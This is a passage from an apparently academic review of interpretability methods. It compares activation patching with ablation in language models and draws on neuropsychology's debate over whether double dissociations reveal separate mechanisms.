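The Yahoo example is atypical. It belongs to the "owned by" relation, for which the MLP's swap index was 0.93. Of the 22 relations that Guo and colleagues examined separately, only half had an index above 0.10.

On the indirect object task, the sign of $\delta$ reverses. The first MLP has a $\delta$ of −0.122, which makes it a substrate, while attention layer 9, which contains the name movers 9.6 and 9.9, has a $\delta$ of +0.446. Guo and colleagues conclude that a component's role depends on the task.

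They also varied what the donor and receiver had in common. In "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", the subject is Yahoo! Tech and the relation is ownership. The table shows the swap index over 141 pairs for each condition.

| What the donor shares with the receiver | First MLP | Attention layer 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither subject nor relation | 0.214 | 0.067 |
| The relation | 0.081 | Little change |
| The subject | 0.172 | 0.014 |

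Sharing the relation removes most of the MLP's effect, and sharing the subject removes most of the attention layer's effect. Guo and colleagues infer that the MLP carries the relation and the attention layer retrieves facts about the subject. Their method also identifies head 9.8, which earlier work had linked to factual retrieval.

This crossover is the best evidence in the paper because it compares swaps with other swaps, so it doesn't depend on how an ablation compares with a swap. However, the same-subject pairs were less closely matched in score than the same-relation pairs. Looser matching should make swaps more disruptive, which biases the comparison against the attention result but may exaggerate the MLP result. How much the crossover can establish about separate mechanisms depends on how much double dissociations can establish in general.

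### What an additive component would show

In Khemais's additive model, a component adds some amount $g(x)$ to the score and nothing else responds when that amount changes. Let $\mu$ be the mean of $g$ over prompts and $V$ its variance. If the donor is independent of the receiver, the average squared changes are:

- $2V$ for a swap, because the donor's and the receiver's deviations from the mean both contribute
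- $V$ for mean ablation, which removes only the receiver's deviation
- $V + \mu^2$ for zero ablation, which also removes the mean

The next table works these out for a component that contributes one of two amounts, each on half of the prompts.

| Contribution to the score | Swap | Mean ablation | Zero ablation | Sign of $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 or −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Positive |
| 3 or 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | Negative |

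Adding a constant of 2 turns the content channel into a substrate, even though the component still distinguishes the prompts just as well. For an additive component, $\delta$ is positive when the variance is larger than the squared mean. The appendix to *Beyond Importance* derives the same formulas and calls the variance "content" and the squared mean "substrate", so the labels are accurate in that sense. But the formulas also include the factor of 2 that makes a swap a stronger intervention than a removal, so a swap can do more damage than zero ablation even if the model is not especially sensitive to wrong information.

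The factor of 2 also weakens one of the paper's robustness checks. Guo and colleagues replaced zeros with the dataset mean and found that the swap still had the larger index, by 0.067 for the first MLP and 0.011 for attention layer 9. They take this as confirmation that the roles don't depend on the type of ablation. But in the additive model with independent donors, a swap has twice the squared effect of mean ablation for every component whose contribution varies, so the check would have classified all of them as content channels.

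Matched donors could change this. If the donor's and receiver's contributions have a correlation of $\rho$, the expected squared change from a swap is $2V(1-\rho)$, which is larger than $V$ only when $\rho$ is below one half. If the component that contributes +1 or −1 has the same value on both prompts in three quarters of the pairs, $\rho$ is 0.5 and the swap's average squared change falls to 1, the same as for mean ablation.

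Matching the donors lowered the index only slightly compared with using random donors from the same task. The index fell from 0.202 to 0.181 for the first MLP and from 0.048 to 0.044 for attention layer 9. In the additive model, both differences imply a correlation of about 0.1. A positive result on the mean-ablation check was therefore nearly guaranteed.

The same check contains a more interesting result that the paper does not discuss. The zero indices below follow from the published differences.

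| Layer | Swap | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First MLP | 0.170 | 0.103 | 0.078 |
| Attention layer 9 | 0.038 | 0.027 | 0.009 |

The swap indices are 1.7 and 1.4 times the mean indices, which is consistent with the additive model if donors and receivers are somewhat correlated. But zero ablation has a smaller effect than mean ablation in both layers, which is impossible under the additive model because $V + \mu^2$ can't be smaller than $V$. Guo and colleagues say that $\delta$ shrinks when they use mean ablation because it is gentler than zero ablation, but a gentler ablation would have made $\delta$ larger.

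The ratio of the swap index to the zero index supports the same conclusion. In the additive model, this ratio can't exceed 2 with independent donors, and a positive correlation lowers that limit. The first MLP's ratio is slightly above the limit in GPT-2 small, at 2.31, but reaches 5.37 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

The rest of the network must therefore limit the damage that zeros cause. Self-repair or rescaling by the final normalization could do this. Guo and colleagues also found that the MLP's effect depends heavily on later layers. When they repeated the MLP swap but held the late attention and MLP layers at their original outputs, the squared change fell by 82%, and the late MLPs, which are nonlinear, accounted for most of this drop.

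### A simpler explanation for the reversed sign

The first MLP at the final token mostly processes the word at that position, because only one attention layer has added information from earlier words. Factual recall prompts end in different words. The Yahoo prompt, for example, ends in "by" and its donor in "in", so the swap may partly make the model treat "in" as the last word. Sentences in the indirect object task end in "to", so a swap between two of them leaves the MLP's output almost unchanged, while zero ablation still removes the model's information about the word. The first MLP would then have a positive $\delta$ on one task and a negative $\delta$ on the other, even though it does the same thing in both.

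The relation result fits this explanation too, since prompts about the same relation often end in the same word. Donor prompts with a different relation but the same last word would help separate the two explanations. If the MLP carries the relation, swapping in activations from these prompts should still do damage.

Guo and colleagues describe the first attention layer in Qwen as the dominant factual component because it has the largest swap index. But its $\delta$ is strongly negative, so by their own rule it is a substrate. The evidence for an early content channel in Qwen comes from the first MLP, whose absolute effect is modest.

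### Disruption and redirection

A large swap effect doesn't show that a component transported content, because squaring the change discards its direction. A transplant causes *disruption* if it only weakens the right answer, and *redirection* if it moves the output towards the donor's answer. Suppose the score is the right answer's logit minus a wrong answer's logit, and these are 8 and 5, while the donor's answer has a logit of 4. One swap lowers the right answer to 5 and changes nothing else. Another does the same but also raises the donor's answer to 9. Both reduce the score from 3 to 0, a squared change of 9, but only the second makes the model give the donor's answer.

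Guo and colleagues also tried donors that had no fact to transport. The table shows the swap index on factual prompts and, in brackets, the share of prompts where the score changed sign.

| Source of the replacement | First MLP | Attention layer 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched factual prompt | 0.181 (13.2%) | 0.044 (6.6%) |
| Random factual prompt | 0.202 (14.0%) | 0.048 (8.4%) |
| Indirect object sentence | 0.196 (18.4%) | 0.083 (12.8%) |
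| Gaussian noise | 0.101 (10.6%) | 0.033 (5.6%) |

In the first MLP, activations from the indirect object task were about as disruptive as those from other factual prompts. In attention layer 9, they were nearly twice as disruptive. In both layers, noise had more than half the effect of activations from other factual prompts. Real activations do more damage than noise, so their content matters somehow, but these figures don't show that the model takes up the donor's fact. To show that, a researcher would have to score the donor's answer against the receiver's, as Wang and colleagues did when they reversed the model's preference through the S-inhibition heads. Guo and colleagues come closest to this on the indirect object task, where they describe interference from the donor's names after swapping attention layer 9.

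Some of the gap between the swap and zero-ablation rankings may also come from squaring the effects before averaging them. The first MLP ranks first under both interventions when zero ablation is measured by its squared effect. Its 9th place under zero ablation apparently comes from ranking by the average drop in the score. If zeroing a layer raises the score by 3 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 3 on the other half, the average drop is 0 but the average squared change is 9.

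Guo and colleagues also tested their ranking by using it to prune the model. They kept the highest-ranked layers, zeroed the outputs of all the others at the final token, and measured accuracy on a forced choice between answers. The intact model scored 91.2%. Each cell shows the accuracy, followed by the share of the original logit difference that remained.

| Ranking | 2 layers kept | 4 layers kept | 8 layers kept |
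|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | 70.0%, 78.5% | 75.4%, 50.2% | 81.6%, 76.4% |
| Zero ablation | 57.4%, 26.4% | 78.0%, 44.9% | 81.4%, 63.6% |
| Random | 59.5%, 26.7% | 63.1%, 35.6% | 67.7%, 40.0% |

When each ranking keeps two layers, the swap ranking selects the first MLP and attention layer 9 and beats the zero ranking's accuracy by 12.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.6 to 18.6). The zero ranking is slightly more accurate with four layers, and the two are almost equal with eight, although the swap ranking still preserves more of the logit difference.

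The paper equates keeping eight layers with deleting 43.6% of the model's parameters, but the researchers zeroed the other layers only at the final token. Those layers still processed all the earlier tokens, so the experiment doesn't show how a smaller model would perform.

### Repair within a prompt and transfer between prompts

Quirke measured the donor's answer directly. The study covers attention heads in three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral) on five kinds of simple computation: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates and clock times. It tests four properties:

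1. *Necessity:* zeroing the head at every token lowers the log probability of the right answer, and does so more on this task than on the others.
2. *Decodability:* a simple classifier can tell from the head's activation which task or operation the prompt calls for.
3. *Repair:* after the ablation, putting the head's own clean activation back at some positions undoes much of the damage.
4. *Transfer:* putting the head's activation from a prompt that calls for one operation into a prompt that calls for another makes the model carry out the first operation.

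The screen for necessity ranked heads by how selectively ablating them damaged a task and kept the top five. This gave 18 combinations of model and task, counting a set of factual questions as a sixth task, and the five heads were cleanly selective in 13 of them. Decodability was a weak test. Classifiers identified the task from the selected heads with an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.93, but in a separate analysis, random heads from the same layers separated the tasks at least as well.

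The clock-time task in Qwen looked promising for transfer. Zeroing the top five heads lowered the log probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, cutting its probability to about 15% of the original value. The largest drop on any other task was 0.486 nats. The leading head, L0H0, seemed to have its effect while the model was processing the question. Restoring its clean activation at prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage from ablating it, compared with only 6% at answer positions.

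Quirke then moved the head's activation from a prompt about adding time to a prompt about subtracting time. The log probability of the donor's answer rose by 1.209, making that answer more than three times as probable. In a control where the donor and receiver called for the same operation, it rose by 1.338, and implausible answers also became more probable. The increase is not evidence of redirection, because the transplant had moved something general about the donor prompt and not the operation. This makes sense for a head in the first layer, which has access only to the words and their positions.

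None of the other heads in the study's main comparison passed the transfer test either:

| Model and task | Head | Damage repaired at prompt positions | Change in log probability of the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | L0H0 | 0.82 | +1.209 (control: +1.338) |
| Llama, digits | L0H5 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison | L8H11 | 0.95 | −0.210 |
| Llama, comparison | L6H4 | 1.04 | −0.015 |
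| Mistral, dates | L25H12 | 1.02 | +0.001 |
| Mistral, comparison | L8H1 | 0.95 | +0.126 (a control moved about as much) |

Repair and transfer are both transplants, but they test different things. A repair copies an activation from an intact run into an ablated run on the same prompt. Restoring the clean activation at every position would undo the ablation, whatever the head does. Quirke's repair test is therefore informative because it shows at which positions restoration works, and so whether the model depends on the head while processing the question or while generating the answer.

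In the additive model, a repair adds back exactly what zero ablation removed, so both measure the head's level, whereas a transfer between prompts measures its contrast. A head that contributes the same amount to addition and subtraction prompts will therefore show full repair and no transfer. Heads such as L0H5 and L25H12 show this pattern, so the additive model is enough to explain their results. Their activations may still differ between operations, but later layers may not use the difference.

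A transfer is also harder because the rest of the model is still processing the receiving prompt, and other heads can read the words in it that indicate subtraction. If the model needs several heads to signal the same operation, as in an AND gate, transplanting one of them will fail even if it carries part of the signal. In some cases Quirke transplanted all five selected heads together without success, but the necessary group might include other heads or MLPs.

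A transplant can also succeed by carrying over the donor's answer instead of the calculation behind it. On arithmetic in Qwen, moving the top five heads' activations at the last four tokens raised the donor's answer by 0.460, and almost all of this came from head L23H12. Restoring that head after ablation repaired the damage only at answer positions. The head seems to support a particular answer instead of choosing the operation, so the transplant may have carried over only the answer.

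### Controls for a transplant

These cases show why it isn't enough to find that a transplant raises the donor's answer, and why we also need to know what else would have raised it. The table lists controls that Quirke describes and the use of random heads in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026).

| Control | What a large effect would suggest |
|---|---|
| The receiver's own activation | The patching procedure itself disturbs the model |
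| A donor with the same operation but different wording | The transplant moves general context |
| A donor with the same answer but a different operation | The transplant moves the answer, or context linked to it |
| A random change of the same size | The model reacts to the size of the change |
| The same number of randomly chosen heads | The effect is not specific to the selected heads |

Which control matters most depends on the claim. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* also uses donors that follow the same rule as the matched donor but contain entirely different tokens. If the transplant still works, the information it carries doesn't depend on the particular tokens. That result would support a claim that the head carries an abstract rule and count against a claim that it carries specific words.

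Negative results need a different kind of control. If a transplant fails, either the activation doesn't carry the operation or the method can't detect it. A *positive control* applies the method to a case where the researcher already knows a transferable state exists.

Quirke's first positive control uses a *function vector*, a single vector that makes a model perform a task. Todd and colleagues introduced the method in 2024. Han-yu Wang explains in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) that researchers look for attention heads whose average outputs over a task's examples recover the right answer when the labels in the examples are wrong. They then add these outputs together. Inserting the sum can make a model produce antonyms, for instance, even though the prompt contains no examples of antonyms.

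In Qwen, adding such a vector to comparison prompts that left the task underspecified raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800. When the prompt specified the opposite comparison, the rate stayed at 0. The method can therefore supply a missing instruction, but this control doesn't show that it can override an existing one, as the head transplants had to.

The second positive control tests overriding in a toy model. Quirke trained a two-layer transformer on addition and subtraction modulo 10 with three random seeds. All three networks learned the task perfectly, but Quirke could find a compact signal for the operation in the residual stream of only one. Adding the average difference between the two operations in that network raised the rate of successful overrides from 0.04 to 0.94, compared with 0.33 for the strongest random change of the same size. The other two networks provide no evidence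 for or against the method, because they had no known signal to recover.

Both positive controls add a vector to the residual stream, whereas the main tests replace the output of individual heads, so the controls don't show that the head transplants would have worked if the heads had carried the operation. Quirke accepts this and says the results don't establish that a transferable state is absent. The full set of transfer controls covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation, each task had 25 prompts, and many transfer results lack confidence intervals.

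An extension to two-step problems such as $(a + b) \times c$ has better statistics. Quirke found a direction in Qwen's residual stream that clearly distinguished addition from subtraction in the first step. Adding it never produced the other operation's answer in 32 attempts each way, which puts the true rate each way below about 11% with 95% confidence. But the edit barely affected the output in one of the two cases and, as before, no positive control showed that an edit at that layer could have worked.

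### When the two tests agree

The heads behind function vectors also provide a case where transplants correctly predicted the effects of ablation. Han-yu Wang gave three Pythia models four labelled examples of a hidden rule, such as "A if the two numbers add up to more than 7", and a new pair of numbers to label. The donor and receiver prompts shared this last pair but followed different rules. Wang restricted each transplant to the head's direct route to the output. Heads that moved the score towards the donor's answer were *writers*, and heads that moved it away were *cancellers*.

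Wang then zeroed each group on 500 new prompts. In all six combinations of model and type of rule, removing the writers lowered the correct label's advantage by 0.25 to 0.99 nats. Removing the cancellers raised it by 0.13 to 0.29 nats and increased accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In one setting, removing the writers lowered the advantage by 0.25 nats and removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29, but removing both had almost no effect, so ablating them only together would have missed two substantial contributions.

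The design of the task may explain why the signs agree. If A and B are the right label about equally often, a head that always favours A helps on some prompts and hurts on others, so its constant preference cancels out in the average. The average effect of zero ablation then reflects the part of the head's contribution that changes with the right answer, which is also what a transplant measures. The agreement doesn't extend to accuracy. On one task, Pythia-1B's accuracy fell from 54.6% to 31.2% when Wang zeroed the writers but rose to 63.4% when Wang replaced them with their means.

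*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) studies the same kind of heads more cautiously. It selects heads by estimating the effect of putting each one's average clean activation into a corrupted run, then measures their importance by zeroing sets of them on clean prompts. Because these interventions differ, the study bases its claims about behaviour only on the ablations.

Agreement between the interventions can also vary within one model. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) applied both to a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. For the heads numbered 0 and 1, the ablation and patching effects both peaked in layers 12 and 13. For the heads numbered 2, the ablation effect peaked in layer 0 and the patching effect in layer 6, so a researcher would choose a different head depending on the test. These results don't conflict about a single component,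 because heads with the same number in different layers normally have separate weights.

### Restoring an answer without being necessary for it

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, compared restoration with removal in models that process both images and text. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B a national flag and asked for the country's capital, then repeated the question with a plain grey image. To test sufficiency, they copied the parts of the internal state associated with the country from the flag run into the grey run. To test necessity, they copied the same parts in the other direction. The second test is close to an ablation, because a grey image carries no information about the country.

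With the largest set of directions Huang and Wang tried, restoring these parts recovered about 85% of the answers, but the parts were both necessary and sufficient in only 15% of cases. This resembles an OR gate, because the model still receives the flag in the necessity test and can get the country from information outside the edited directions. When they edited the parts associated with the capital, necessity was higher, perhaps because fewer alternative routes remain so close to the answer.

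They repeated the country test on nine models from three families. As model size increased, necessity fell in every family, while sufficiency rose in Gemma and DeepSeek but fell in Qwen. *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also measures necessity and repair separately, and finds that the gap between them depends on the test material. In Gemma, the two measures differed widely on one set of image questions and did not differ on another.

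## The double-dissociation argument and its critics

If one component matters only when ablated and another only when transplanted, a researcher might conclude that the two tests have found two different mechanisms. This reasoning resembles an argument from neuropsychology, the study of how brain damage affects mental abilities. In a *double dissociation*, one injury impairs task 1 but spares task 2, and another does the reverse. Neuropsychologists have long treated this pattern as evidence that the tasks depend on different mechanisms, although they disagree about how strong the evidence is.

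### Crossed deficits

Hans-Lukas Teuber brought the term into modern neuropsychology in 1955. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, explains the problem that Teuber wanted to solve. Damage to both temporal lobes impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight. This could mean that the temporal lobes serve vision in particular, or only that visual discrimination is more vulnerable to temporal damage than other abilities are. Teuber proposed looking for an injury elsewhere with the opposite effect:

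| Patient | Telling things apart by touch | Telling things apart by sight |
|---|---|---|
| A, with temporal-lobe damage | Spared | Impaired |
| B, with damage elsewhere | Impaired | Spared |

Two memory patients, HM and KF, are a real example of a double dissociation. After surgeons removed parts of HM's medial temporal lobes, he could not form long-term memories of new events, but he could still repeat six digits in order. KF had damage to the left parietal lobe from a head injury. When he heard two digits, he could recall only the first, yet he scored normally on a test of long-term learning.

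Later cognitive neuropsychologists dropped Teuber's requirement that the injuries be in different places, because they wanted to identify components of the mind, not areas of the brain. In a neural network, the researcher always knows where the damage is, so a double dissociation from ablating two different components meets both Teuber's definition and the later one.

### What one dissociation leaves open

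Patient A's case alone would show little, because telling two things apart might be harder by sight than by touch. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) compares this to a person with a damaged knee who can walk but not run. Both activities depend on the knee, but walking demands less of it. The crossed pattern was supposed to rule out this explanation, because if sight were just the harder task, no injury should impair touch and leave sight intact.

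Tim Shallice, who analysed the argument at length in 1988, showed that it depends on which scores we compare. Suppose both tasks use the same system. Task 1 tolerates mild damage and then collapses, while task 2 gets steadily worse:

| State of the system | Score on task 1 | Score on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 100% | 100% |
| Patient A, 30% damaged | 95% | 70% |
| Patient B, 80% damaged | 5% | 20% |

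Patient A does better on task 1 than on task 2, and patient B does better on task 2 than on task 1, even though both have damage to the same system, in different amounts. Shallice called this pattern a *resource artefact*. To exclude it, we have to compare the patients with each other on each task. Patient A must do better than patient B on task 1, and patient B must do better than patient A on task 2. In the table, patient A does better than patient B on both. If losing more of a resource never improves performance, the patient with less of it can't do better than the other on any task, so one resource can't explain a result in which each patient does better than the other on one task.

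The same applies to ablations. Ablating one head must lower accuracy more on task 1 than on task 2, and ablating another head must do the reverse. Ablating the first head must also lower accuracy on task 1 more than ablating the second does, and lower accuracy on task 2 less.

A single dissociation can still be informative if a theory rules it out. In the 1960s, the dominant model of memory held that information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. On that model, KF's poor short-term memory should have ruined his long-term learning. It didn't, which counted against the model even without the contrasting case of HM. Nick Chater similarly argues that a single dissociation, in patients who can read real words but not made-up ones, challenges some network models of reading.

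### From crossed deficits to separate mechanisms

Davies identifies three assumptions that neuropsychologists rely on when they move from patients to the structure of the healthy mind:

- *Modularity:* the mind consists of somewhat independent components.
- *Subtractivity:* damage can impair or remove components but can't create new ones, and the undamaged components go on working as before.
- *Universality:* healthy people all have the same arrangement of components, so two patients can provide evidence about one structure.

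Given these assumptions, the simplest explanation of HM and KF is that each lost something that one kind of memory needs and the other does not. The two kinds of memory could still share other parts. Bergeron, in *Functional independence and cognitive architecture*, points out that a double dissociation between recognizing faces and recognizing objects suggests only that each ability uses at least one subsystem that the other doesn't. The two abilities clearly share others, such as those that analyse simple visual features.

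Language models satisfy universality because the researcher damages copies of the same network. They often violate subtractivity because other heads can change their outputs after an ablation, as they do in GPT-2 small when the name movers are ablated. Researchers are usually trying to establish modularity, so they can't also assume it.

Even a properly crossed pattern has other explanations. Davies describes a system with two modules that both tasks need, in which task 1 depends more heavily on one module and task 2 on the other. Partial damage to each module produces crossed deficits, although neither module serves only one task. Shallice gives an example with no relevant modules. One patient may be blind at 9 degrees from the centre of vision and see well at 15 degrees, while another has the reverse pattern. The two patients form a double dissociation, but their injuries affect different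 parts of one continuous map.

### Crossed deficits in a single network

Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, showed that a trained network can behave in this way. The network mapped each word's spelling to its meaning. A feedforward pathway produced a rough version of the meaning, and a recurrent pathway refined it over several steps. Every word used both pathways. Concrete words, such as "cat", had more features of meaning than abstract words, such as "fact", so the recurrent pathway supported them more strongly.

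Davies reports that removing 20% of the feedforward connections severely impaired the reading of abstract words and relatively spared concrete ones, while removing 70% of the recurrent connections impaired concrete words more. The network had no module for either kind of word, but the two kinds depended on the feedforward and recurrent pathways to different degrees. From these results, one could correctly infer that the network had two parts with different functions, but not that it had a separate module for each kind of word.

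According to Malharin and colleagues, random damage to either pathway of Plaut's network could also produce either deficit, although each pathway had a typical deficit. This result is harder to reconcile with modules. They looked for the same result in a simpler network, which mapped spelling directly to meaning and had recurrent connections only among its meaning units. They trained ten versions on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words, made ten copies of each version, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random.

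After damage to the connections from spelling to meaning, most of the 100 copies did worse on abstract words than on concrete ones, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. Damage to the recurrent connections led only to a deficit on concrete words. Malharin and colleagues count the first result as a double dissociation from damage to a single set of connections. But their criterion is lenient, because a copy could count even if it did only slightly worse on one kind of word. With 100 noisy copies, we would expect some to do worse on abstract words and others on concrete words. Neuropsychologists often require a statistically significant difference between a patient's two scores, which would exclude many such cases.

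Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow used a stricter criterion in 2006. They trained a single network to produce plurals and past tenses, then damaged it in 13,720 ways, each time removing a random 1% of its connections. They called performance intact if it was at least 95% of the original level and impaired if it was 50% or less. In 126 damaged networks, regular verbs were intact and irregular ones were impaired. Only one had the reverse pattern, but one is enough to complete a double dissociation. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (Juola and Plunkett, 2000) describes such cases as the tails of a bell curve.

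The single reverse case illustrates a risk in searching a language model for selective components. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs. If a researcher measures every head on two tasks and reports the pair with the most strongly crossed effects, that pair will look impressive even if much of the variation is noise. The researcher would have to show the same pattern on new prompts, and should also report how common weaker and opposite patterns are.

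### Reversed association

A single mechanism can also produce crossed deficits without random damage. Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argue that one process can mimic both a single and a double dissociation. Shallice's comparison between patients rules out a shared resource only if having more of that resource harms neither task. Suppose a head suppresses words that have already appeared. Weakening it harms a task in which repetition is wrong, and strengthening it harms a task in which repetition is right, so changes to the same head produce crossed deficits.

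Christopher Kello and colleagues produced a similar result by changing a trained network's *input gain*, a single number that multiplied the total input to each hidden unit. When they lowered it, the network did better on new items that followed the general rule than on exceptions. When they raised it, the network did better on the exceptions.

Dunn and Kirsner proposed looking for a stronger pattern, which they called *reversed association*. Scores on two tasks must change in the same direction between some conditions and in opposite directions between others. An invented example needs three conditions:

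| Condition | Score on task 1 | Score on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 40% | 40% |
| Y | 60% | 60% |
| Z | 80% | 50% |

Both scores rise from X to Y, so if a single process controls them, it must either help both tasks or harm both. From Y to Z one score rises and the other falls, so the process would have to help one task and harm the other, which contradicts the first comparison. Kadlec and van Rooij conclude that reversed association is enough to infer at least two processes.

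This proof also assumes that strengthening a process always moves a given task's score in the same direction. Trained networks may not satisfy this assumption. Kello and colleagues' network produced every item in its training set correctly at the original gain, so changing the gain in either direction could only reduce accuracy on those items. If performance on two tasks falls off at different rates above and below the original setting, changing a single number, such as the gain, can also produce a reversed association.

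### The charge of circularity

In 2001, Guy Van Orden, Bruce Pennington and Gregory Stone raised a different objection, about how researchers find double dissociations. Few patients have one perfectly selective deficit, so researchers must decide which patients are pure enough to count. Van Orden and colleagues argue that this decision already assumes that the mind is modular. Researchers with rival theories of reading propose different modules, so they disagree about which patients are pure. Each disagreement leads them to search for purer cases and add reasons for excluding patients. When patients fit no existing module, researchers propose new modules, and nothing ends this process. Goldberg (1995), in *Rise and Fall of Modular Orthodoxy*, also argues that inferring modules from strong dissociations is circular.

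The objection is convincing when researchers set aside cases that don't fit, but weaker when they treat modularity as one hypothesis among several and let the data count against it. Researchers who study language models are in a better position than neuropsychologists because they can ablate every component and report all the results, instead of waiting for a pure case. But their reasoning can still be circular if they define a task's mechanism as the components that affect only that task, then present the selectivity of those components as a finding.

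### An inference to the best explanation

Davies accepts that double dissociations don't prove that modules exist, but denies that cognitive neuropsychologists ever needed such a proof. Teuber wrote that double dissociation was necessary for "conclusive proof" that a brain area serves a specific function. Shallice complained in 1988 that researchers had begun to treat explanations in terms of separate subsystems as though they followed logically from the dissociations. In Davies's view, the argument from double dissociation is an *inference to the best explanation*, like most arguments in science. Researchers compare explanations and prefer the one that best accounts for all the evidence. A network such as Plaut's adds another possible explanation, but doesn't show that it is the right one for any patient.

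Reading disorders provide an example of such a comparison. Some patients with brain damage read "pint" as if it rhymed with "mint", but can read regular words and made-up words such as "slint". Others read real words well but fail on made-up ones. A dual-route model explains the two disorders as damage to separate routes, one that looks up whole words and one that converts letters to sounds by rule.

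In the rival triangle model, the direct route from spelling to sound learns to read all three kinds of words, and a second route through meaning helps with exceptions like "pint". Losing the second route exposes the first route's weakness on these exceptions. Both models can explain the double dissociation, so choosing between them requires other evidence. For instance, some patients have lost much of their knowledge of word meanings but still read exceptions correctly. Supporters of the triangle model reply that people differ in how much they relied on meaning before their injury. Max Coltheart, who helped develop the dual-route model, considers this reply unfalsifiable.

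Davies also expresses the argument in terms of probability. Let $T_2$ be a theory with two routes, $T_1$ a theory with one, and $DD$ the observed double dissociation. By Bayes' theorem,

$$\frac{\Pr(T_2 \mid DD)}{\Pr(T_1 \mid DD)} = \frac{\Pr(DD \mid T_2)}{\Pr(DD \mid T_1)} \times \frac{\Pr(T_2)}{\Pr(T_1)}$$

The observation favours two routes if it is more likely under $T_2$ than under $T_1$. It may still leave $T_1$ more probable overall if the other evidence strongly supports it. From Plunkett and Bandelow's results, Davies estimates $\Pr(DD \mid T_1)$ at about 1.3 in a million. This matches the chance that two of their damaged networks, drawn at random, have the opposite deficits:

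$$2 \times \frac{126}{13{,}720} \times \frac{1}{13{,}720} \approx 0.0000013$$

If a researcher searches for such a pair, the estimate is too low, because the relevant probability is the chance that the search succeeds. A search of 13,720 new random lesions of the same size would have about a 63% chance of finding at least one case as rare as the reverse pattern. If a two-route network were also almost certain to produce a crossed pair in a search that large, finding one would hardly favour either theory.

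The relative frequency of the two deficits would be more informative. In the single network, one deficit was 126 times as common as the other, while Plunkett and Bandelow would expect the frequencies to be closer in a network with two routes. They also accept that a double dissociation is stronger evidence when the injuries don't overlap.

Machery (2012), in *Dissociations in Neuropsychology and Cognitive Neuroscience*, defends dissociations by comparing them with brain imaging. Imaging researchers often infer that two tasks involve different processes because the tasks activate different brain areas. Machery argues that these inferences are weaker than those based on dissociations. This defence is only comparative, so it is compatible with most of the criticism. Chater accepts that dissociations can be good evidence in particular cases, but rejects double dissociation as a general method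 for discovering the structure of the mind.

### A test on a microprocessor

The dispute is hard to settle with patients because nobody knows the true structure of the mind. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to a device that engineers understand completely. They simulated the 3,510-transistor processor of an early Atari games console and ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on it. They disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started.

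Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games. Some of these stopped only one, so a researcher could claim to have found one transistor specific to Donkey Kong and another specific to Space Invaders. Such a pair would form a perfect double dissociation, with no partial deficits and no noise.

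Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". The chip's transistors make up general-purpose circuits, such as those that add two numbers, and none is specialized for a game. The games differ in which circuits they need. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needs among these three games might be essential for many others. The transistors also don't adapt when one fails, so the chip satisfies subtractivity and self-repair can't explain the misleading result.

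Bergeron's modest conclusion holds here, since Donkey Kong does need something that Space Invaders does not. The error is to assume that a part's function is the task that fails without it. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have been more informative if they could have isolated a single operation, for example by making the processor repeat the same calculation at every step. In *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, Chater and Ganis (1991) damage the parts of a simple electrical system and similarly argue that double dissociations in a modular system typically don't reveal what its modules are.

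### Formal and functional competence in language models

Neuroscientists have used brain imaging and other evidence to argue that the human brain processes language separately from reasoning and other kinds of thought. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked for a similar division in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. *Formal competence* is the ability to produce correct language, and *functional competence* is the ability to use it for purposes such as reasoning or recalling facts.

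They chose five formal tasks and five functional tasks. The formal tasks included making verbs agree with their subjects and forming plurals of made-up words. The functional tasks included the indirect object task, keeping track of which object is in which box, and naming capital cities. For each task, they ranked the connections between components by how much they estimated the model's score depended on each one. They then kept the smallest set of top-ranked connections that preserved at least 85% of performance when activations from corrupted prompts replaced those on all other connections.

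They compared the resulting circuits in two ways. *Overlap* is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. *Cross-task faithfulness* is the share of the model's performance on one task that another task's circuit preserves.

| Tasks compared | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
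| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

Formal circuits share only slightly more connections with each other than with functional circuits, so overlap provides almost no evidence of a division between the two groups. Faithfulness provides some evidence, because when Hanna and colleagues grouped the tasks by which circuits could perform them, all the formal tasks fell into one cluster, separate from the functional tasks. The formal tasks also grouped together when the circuits consisted of whole components or of single neurons.

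The faithfulness scores are low even within each group. A typical formal circuit preserves only about a tenth of the performance on another formal task, so these circuits are far from interchangeable. A low score is also ambiguous, because a circuit that contains nearly everything another task needs may still score close to zero if it lacks one essential connection.

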